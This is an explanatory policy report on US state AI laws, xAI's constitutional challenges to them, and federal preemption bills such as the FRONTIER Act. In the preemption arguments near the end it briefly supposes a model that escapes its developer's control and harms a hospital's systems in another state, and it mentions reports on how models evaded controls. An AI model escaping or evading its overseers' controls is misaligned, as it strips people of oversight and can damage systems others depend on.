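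In its appeal, xAI called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California's attorney general replied that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" that helps consumers choose between products (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The judges had not ruled by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

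Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, considers the case worth following because it previews arguments that could be used against other laws besides this modest one. Frontier AI laws are an obvious target for such arguments.

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). The training data summary that AB 2013 requires is closer to an emissions count, because both report facts about what a company has done. The catastrophic risk assessments that SB 53 makes large developers summarise are closer to a financial risk report, because both involve judgements about the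 future. The ruling therefore suggests that SB 53 may be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than AB 2013.

The free speech argument against Colorado's 2024 act was that the law made developers embed "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity in their models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The argument's weakness is that the act dealt with decisions about jobs, loans and housing, which states have long regulated even when they are expressed in words. An employer cannot defend a "men only" notice as free speech, for example. The argument would be much stronger against a law on what a chatbot may tell users about race or politics.

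### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota's legislature passed its nudify ban by 197 votes to 1 in spring 2026. The law bars anyone who controls a website, app or piece of software from letting users create realistic images of a real person's intimate parts that the original photo did not show. Penalties run up to $500,000, and victims can sue. xAI reads the law as making a company liable whether or not it knew about the image (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*).

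xAI says its own policies already ban such images, and it has sued users who evade its controls. It calls the statute overbroad because it restricts speech by content. Strict liability is probably its best practical argument. No filter stops every user, and a company that owes $500,000 for a failure might also block lawful pictures, such as a medical illustration.

xAI's case against Minnesota's ban on nude deepfakes is hard to win because the company is challenging the whole law before the state has enforced it. In its brief, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) relied on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), under which xAI must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its constitutional ones. That is hard to show when the law typically applies to fake nude pictures of people who never agreed to them. Minnesota also argues that xAI cannot sue on its users' behalf, according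 to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026).

The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, arguing that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warning that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry. It took no position on the injunction. Minnesota says it passed the law partly to combat child sexual abuse material, so the case shows that the order's exception for child safety does little to restrain the department in court.

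Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after its enactment to sue. He wrote that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). He did not decide the free speech question (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law*, 2026). On 9 September he also refused to suspend the law during the appeal (Miller, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*, 2026).

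The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, then paused the state's AI nudification ban during xAI's appeal, which the district judge had refused to do. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the court's one-sentence order gave no reasons. The order is weak evidence of who will win, though the court does not suspend such laws automatically. In February it had declined to block Minnesota's law on election deepfakes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026).

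The nudification ban had some effect during its two months in force. xAI had changed its Grok tool in Minnesota before Judge Frank ruled, according to *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026).

### Equal protection

Under the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, courts are very suspicious of laws that sort people by race. The Justice Department (2026) argues that Colorado's 2024 act violated the clause by requiring companies to prevent even unintentional disparate impact and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. The department's complaint, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, predicted that companies would adjust their software to remove differences between groups, until "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance".

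Disparate impact law is in tension with equal protection, and in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), Justice Scalia warned that the Supreme Court would eventually have to decide whether the two are compatible. But the Court has never held them incompatible, and a ruling for the Justice Department on this point could also threaten the ordinary employment claims that courts have accepted since *Griggs* in 1971.

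The Colorado act also required reasonable care, not equal results. A company whose software marked down applicants with career gaps could stop counting the gaps against anyone, without considering applicants' sex. The diversity exemption was easier to challenge, but a judge could strike it and leave the rest in force.

The equal protection claim made it easier for the federal government to join the case, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States intervene in such cases if the attorney general certifies that they have general public importance. The judge admitted the Justice Department on 24 April 2026, the day it asked. Bloomberg Government describes the intervention as the Trump administration's first court action to limit states' power over AI.

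### Interstate commerce after *Ross*

The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred that this power also limits state laws even when Congress has not acted, a doctrine called the *dormant Commerce Clause*. The executive order lists interstate commerce as a ground for the task force's lawsuits and alleges that some states regulate beyond their borders.

The Commerce Clause argument against state AI laws became much weaker in 2023, when the Supreme Court decided *National Pork Producers v. Ross*. The Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined pigs. Farmers in other states raised nearly all the pork Californians ate, so the law changed how farms operated far from California. All nine justices agreed that such effects do not automatically make a law invalid. The clause mainly forbids states to favour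 local firms over outsiders. Some justices would still weigh a law's burden on trade against its local benefits, so a challenge could still succeed.

AI laws usually treat in-state and out-of-state developers alike, and California's laws fall heavily on companies based in the state. A developer may find it cheaper to change its model everywhere than to make a separate version for one state, but the pork farmers faced the same choice. Grok's changes in Minnesota show that at least some features can differ by state.

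A challenge has a better chance if a law directly controls sales in other states. In June 2025 the Eighth Circuit upheld an injunction against Minnesota's limit on generic drug prices because the limit probably regulated transactions "wholly outside of Minnesota" (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025)). If a third state restricted what a Texas developer could sell to an Ohio hospital, its law would have the same problem. AB 2013, by contrast, applies to systems that developers make available in California.

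xAI included a commerce claim in its Colorado suit. Jenner & Block notes, however, that the Justice Department's complaint does not mention the act's effects on other states. The department may have thought the claim too weak after *Ross*, or it may have kept to equal protection because that claim gave it a right to join the case.

### What the Colorado stay covers

No judge has ruled on any of xAI's arguments against Colorado. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge approved a stay, or pause, that xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had jointly requested. xAI must ask for an injunction within 28 days after the state adopts final rules. Weiser may not investigate or penalise any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court decides that request.

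The stay also covers any replacement for the 2024 act that legislators passed in the same session, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026). It therefore appears to cover the rewritten act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The stay's wording does not limit the protection to xAI.

If Weiser adopts final rules on 31 December 2026, xAI will have until 28 January to file. The judge in California took 47 days to decide xAI's request. At that pace, a Colorado ruling on a request filed on 28 January would come on 16 March. Weiser could never pursue violations that occurred through 30 March, so companies would have had binding duties for three months that no one could enforce. The rewrite removed the duty of care that xAI had attacked, so xAI might also drop the case, and the parties could then ask the court to lift the stay.

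### Did the threat cause Colorado's rewrite?

Governor Jared Polis signed the rewrite five weeks after xAI sued and 20 days after the Justice Department joined the case. AI Law Wiki (2026) describes the new act as an attempt to address the concerns raised by the suit and the federal intervention. The timing fits that account, but opponents in Colorado had already been fighting the original act for two years.

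Polis had asked for changes when he signed the original act, and again in a letter the following month. In August 2025 Weiser called the act "really problematic", and xAI (2026) quoted him against the state in its complaint. Polis called a special session that month partly to fix the act, but legislators only delayed its start. In March 2026, before the lawsuit, he released a framework that replaced bias audits and detailed mitigation plans with notices. His office said the framework had broad support from industry and consumer advocates.

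The rewrite largely followed Polis's framework, so its main ideas did not come from the lawsuit. The lawsuit probably did not create the urgency either, because the old act was due to take effect on 30 June. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 act, told Bloomberg Government that settling such a bill at the end of a session was "par for the course". The stay gave legislators a reason to wait, since it removed the immediate threat of enforcement. The executive order is a more plausible cause because it singled out Colorado three months before Polis released his framework. But he and the technology industry had wanted similar changes long before.

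The lawsuit's clearest result is the stay. Weiser is also writing the final rules knowing that xAI and the Justice Department will read them before deciding what to challenge. Jenner & Block suggested that he might use the rules to satisfy industry and placate the federal government. On at least one point, his August draft did the opposite. It would restore the requirement to give specific reasons for a rejection, which legislators had removed.

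Federal pressure did not stop states whose officials wanted a law. Minnesota enacted its nudification ban less than two weeks after the Justice Department joined the Colorado case, and Illinois enacted its frontier law in July. In Colorado, by contrast, the governor and Attorney General Weiser both disliked the act they were supposed to defend, and Weiser agreed to the stay without making xAI argue for an injunction.

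## What a federal preemption statute would displace

A president can oppose state AI laws only through federal officials, grants and lawsuits, but Congress can override those laws directly. The number of state experiments that would survive depends on the wording of the statute's preemption clause, which displaces state law, and its savings clause, which lists what remains in force.

### Three existing clauses

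The *Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act* (HIPAA, 1996), the source of federal medical privacy rules, lets a contrary state privacy law stand if it is "more stringent". For example, if the federal rules let a hospital send a record to another clinic without asking the patient, but a state requires written consent, the hospital must get it. California also lets patients sue over the careless release of their records, which HIPAA does not.

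The *CAN-SPAM Act* (2003) overrides any state law that "expressly regulates" commercial email, except to the extent that the law prohibits "falsity or deception". It leaves general state laws in place, such as those on trespass, contracts and computer crime. Three months before Congress passed the act, California had banned unsolicited commercial email unless the recipient had agreed to it, and had let recipients sue for $1,000 a message. The federal act lets companies send such email until the recipient objects. It took effect on the same day as California's ban and displaced it, so California never got to test whether the stricter rule would work.

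COPPA, the federal children's privacy act, bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent" with its own treatment of the same conduct. In *Jones v. Google* (2023), families sued Google under state law, accusing it of tracking children on YouTube for advertising without parental consent. Google argued that private suits were inconsistent with COPPA because the act lets only officials sue. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, holding that a state law forbidding what COPPA already forbids is consistent with it, even if the state adds a remedy. It is less clear whether a state may forbid what COPPA allows, for example by requiring parental consent for 15-year-olds.

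### The moratorium and the White House recommendations

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium covered laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but not laws that make AI easier to use. General laws would have survived only if they treated AI like comparable technology. Supporters offered to cut the ten years to five, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), an essay from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the moratorium would have replaced state laws with essentially nothing.

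In legislative recommendations sent to Congress on 20 March 2026, the White House proposed that states should not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be lawful without it, or punish developers for what other people do with their models. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, as well as control over their own use of AI. The recommendations contain no statutory text, so terms such as "unduly burden" are undefined.

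Members of Congress were also drafting bills that spring. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed "one federal rulebook for AI", while House Democrats introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to protect states' power to pass AI laws, Biometric Update reported.

### The June draft

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties for frontier developers with a three-year ban on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Bullock finds that the draft copied some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53, California's frontier AI law.

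The sponsors described the draft's effect on state law in mild terms. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) says the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. It would preempt AB 2013, California's law on training data summaries, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated images. But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

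The draft defined development as what a developer does before deployment, including choosing training objectives, fine-tuning a model and deciding whether it is safe to release. Laws on deployment and use would survive. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the line is clear, because many state laws cover both stages. Suppose a state forbids companies from offering a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The law regulates a product on the market, but a company that can comply only by retraining its model could argue that the law regulates development.

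Bullock thinks judges might accept that argument. The draft's phrase, "specifically regulating", appears in no existing preemption statute. CAN-SPAM's "expressly regulates" directs a judge to the wording of the state law, but the draft's phrase might direct a judge to the law's effect. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law barred states from adding rules for slaughterhouses, and although California had technically regulated sales, the Court found that the ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

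Bullock reads the draft as displacing Texas's AI act, Colorado's rewritten act and some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions. He is probably right about Texas, whose act forbids developing AI with certain intentions. He is less convincing on Colorado, because most of its duties fall on employers and other deployers. A judge could strike down the developers' duty to supply documents but leave in place the requirements for notices, corrections and human reviews.

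Trahan's office says the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. But states would collect no evidence in the meantime. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and if the draft became law that day, New York could not enforce its act until 2030. Congress would then have to decide, without any results from New York, whether to renew the ban. Bullock worries more about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029, as models become more dangerous.

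### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees that day. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, had opposed the June draft but endorsed the new bill, according to Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the bill's preemption and to its lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

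Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas:

- disclosure of information about catastrophic risks;
- outside audits and verification of how developers handle those risks;
- reports of safety incidents to government.

The savings clause leaves in place general laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and rules on states' own purchase and use of AI. Unlike the June draft, the section has no expiry date.

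The word "new" could mean obligations that a state creates after the federal act passes, which would spare SB 53, or obligations that go beyond the federal ones. The sponsors evidently intend the clause to reach existing laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as its targets. A judge would give the text more weight than the summary, but the words "adopt or enforce" also suggest that the clause covers existing laws.

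The bill would also leave some gaps between the old rules and the new ones. Section 9 would take effect on enactment, but large developers would have a year to publish their first federal safety framework. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, developers could stop following SB 53's framework rules that day and would have no comparable obligation until 1 March 2028.

Federal preemption would end the state framework requirement for some companies without replacing it. A company with $600 million in revenue last year and $800 million in AI spending over three years can be a large developer in California, which counts only revenue. The federal bill's threshold also includes at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so this company would not need a framework, though it would still have to publish reports on its new frontier models.

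Section 9 covers developers of every size, although the federal duties apply only to frontier developers. This may not matter much for disclosure and audits, because the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models. A state could therefore argue that it can still require safety disclosures from a company with a small model specialised in biology. But the incident clause covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" and does not mention frontier models. It could stop a state from requiring a developer of any size to report that its chatbot had encouraged adults to harm themselves.

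The three areas do not include safety standards or shutdown orders. Governor Newsom's advisers recommended in November that California adopt both, along with independent testing and broader incident reports. Section 9 would preempt the testing and reporting rules but might not preempt the standards and shutdown orders. In that case, California could order a developer to shut down a model but could not require it to explain how it tests its models. The bill's emergency procedure would be the only way for federal officials to halt a model over an imminent catastrophe, but that restriction does not mention states. A court might still find that a state shutdown order conflicts with the federal scheme.

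A provision outside section 9 would also displace state law. It would make a licensed verifier immune from state lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for wilful misconduct that kills or seriously injures someone. If a careless verifier missed a flaw and the model then did $2 billion of damage to a power grid, the grid's owner could sue the developer but not the verifier.

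In return, state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. For the rules on verifiers, however, a federal suit would block or pause a state's suit over the same violation.

### The November plans and the next Congress

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline for revising the FRONTIER Act that calls for a federal floor instead of a ceiling. The same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a rival outline, the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and allow emergency action against dangerous models. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, stresses that it leaves room for her state's own safeguards.

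*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act's sponsors had turned their outline into a discussion draft by 4 December. It counts the act among three serious frontier AI bills, along with Trahan's revised act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a developer releases an advanced model. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws, which the paper calls a remarkable shift.

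The main exception is a Senate bill that Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would impose a duty of care on developers, let the federal government block model releases, and override state AI laws. The senators had not published any text, so it was unclear which state laws it would override.

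All these bills, including H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act as introduced, will lapse if they have not passed by 3 January 2027, when the present Congress ends. Sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in the Congress elected on 3 November 2026, which will choose its own committee leaders. Opponents in the Senate can usually block a bill that lacks 60 votes, so a preemption clause will probably still need support from both parties. President Trump wants a national standard that overrides state rules, and he can veto a bill without one.

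### Which state laws would survive

The table applies each proposal to seven laws and puts the statutory words that cause the doubt in quotation marks. The last column assumes that the final text matches the outlines.

| Law | 2025 moratorium | White House recommendations | June 2026 draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced | November 2026 House plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPA (Illinois, biometric data) | Probably survives as a general law | Probably survives, but doubtful for training data, since consent rules may regulate development | Survives | Survives | Survives |
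| SOPIPA (California, student data) | Probably survives as a general law | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Local Law 144 (New York City, hiring audits) | Displaced | Doubtful, since an audit may unduly burden a lawful use | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| Colorado's 2026 act (automated decisions) | Displaced | Doubtful for the same reason | Deployers' duties survive, developers' documents doubtful: "specifically regulating" | Survives | Survives |
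| SB 53 (California, frontier models) | Displaced | Displaced | Mostly displaced | Mostly displaced, unless "new" spares existing laws | Survives |
| RAISE Act (New York, frontier models) | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced, unless "new" spares existing laws | Survives |
| SB 813 (California, voluntary verification) | Doubtful: "regulate" | Probably survives | Doubtful: "specifically regulating" | Probably survives, since it puts no "obligations" on developers | Survives |

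SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive the FRONTIER Act, because an employee's warning is not a disclosure "by a developer". They would matter more than they do now, since the federal bill has none.

The line between development and use matters most for newer laws. The June draft would leave SOPIPA in place but probably displace California's 2026 ban on training AI with student data, because training is part of development. The FRONTIER Act would leave that ban in place because the ban does not address catastrophic risk.

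### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption argue that separate state rules are costly, that one state's rules affect people in all the others, and that only the federal government has the expertise to oversee frontier models. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a way to prevent a "patchwork of state regulations". The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports supporters' view that consistent national standards would help innovation.

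The best-known cost estimate is a 2022 projection by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours preemption, that 50 state privacy laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year. Most states have since copied one model, which makes each further law cheaper to obey. Nobody appears to have measured the cost of the three frontier laws. It is probably low, because all three centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer that meets New York's shorter reporting deadline also meets California's.

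Developers' costs would rise if state laws diverged. If each of the 50 states added $1 million a year in separate legal work, the $50 million total would be 1% of revenue for a developer earning $5 billion and 10% for one earning $500 million. But the cost argument is stronger against laws like Colorado's, which covers small employers as well as large ones. The FRONTIER Act would leave Colorado's law in force and displace the laws that bind only a handful of very large companies.

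The argument about effects across state lines is stronger. A California rule that changes a model may also change it for people in Ohio, who cannot vote in California. But the frontier laws mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, which does not change the product Ohioans use. A model that escapes its developer's control in California can also damage a hospital's computers in Ohio, whether or not Ohio has a law. Congress is better placed than any state to deal with such harms, but a federal floor would protect Ohio without displacing stricter state laws.

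Bullock makes the best case for federal expertise, arguing that if AI becomes a serious threat to national security, only the federal government will have the staff and legal powers to respond, and it cannot build that capacity in a few days. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, which now receives $15 million. Even $15 million is more than 300 times what Colorado budgeted for the first year of its AI act. Bullock also notes that xAI meets SB 53's requirements with a bare-bones safety framework, which federal rules on minimum quality could prevent.

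He cites an episode from June 2026 to show what happens without a federal statute. Worried about the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using it, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public. Whether or not the decision was wise, officials had to improvise with powers that Congress had designed for other purposes, and the company had no hearing.

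The best reply is that all this supports passing a federal law, not cancelling state ones. Bullock calls the June draft the best federal framework so far but thinks its broad preemption would make it do more harm than good. Federal capacity also depends on who runs the agency. He notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had shown scepticism about AI safety. If the department enforced the federal rules weakly, a ceiling would stop states from compensating with stricter rules.

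Supporters of preemption also have a security argument, because reports about how a model evaded its controls would be useful to attackers, and every state office that receives them adds to the risk of theft. But Congress could solve this problem without a general ceiling on state rules by having developers report to one federal office that shares the reports securely with states. California's and New York's laws already leave room for this.

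None of these arguments shows that a national rule must also be a ceiling. Bullock would accept a narrower deal in which Congress replaces state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports with equally strong federal ones and leaves other state laws alone. Congress may also be unable to pass any federal law without a ceiling. Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before Trahan agreed in June. By early December she had dropped it from her own plan, but no frontier bill had passed with or without preemption.
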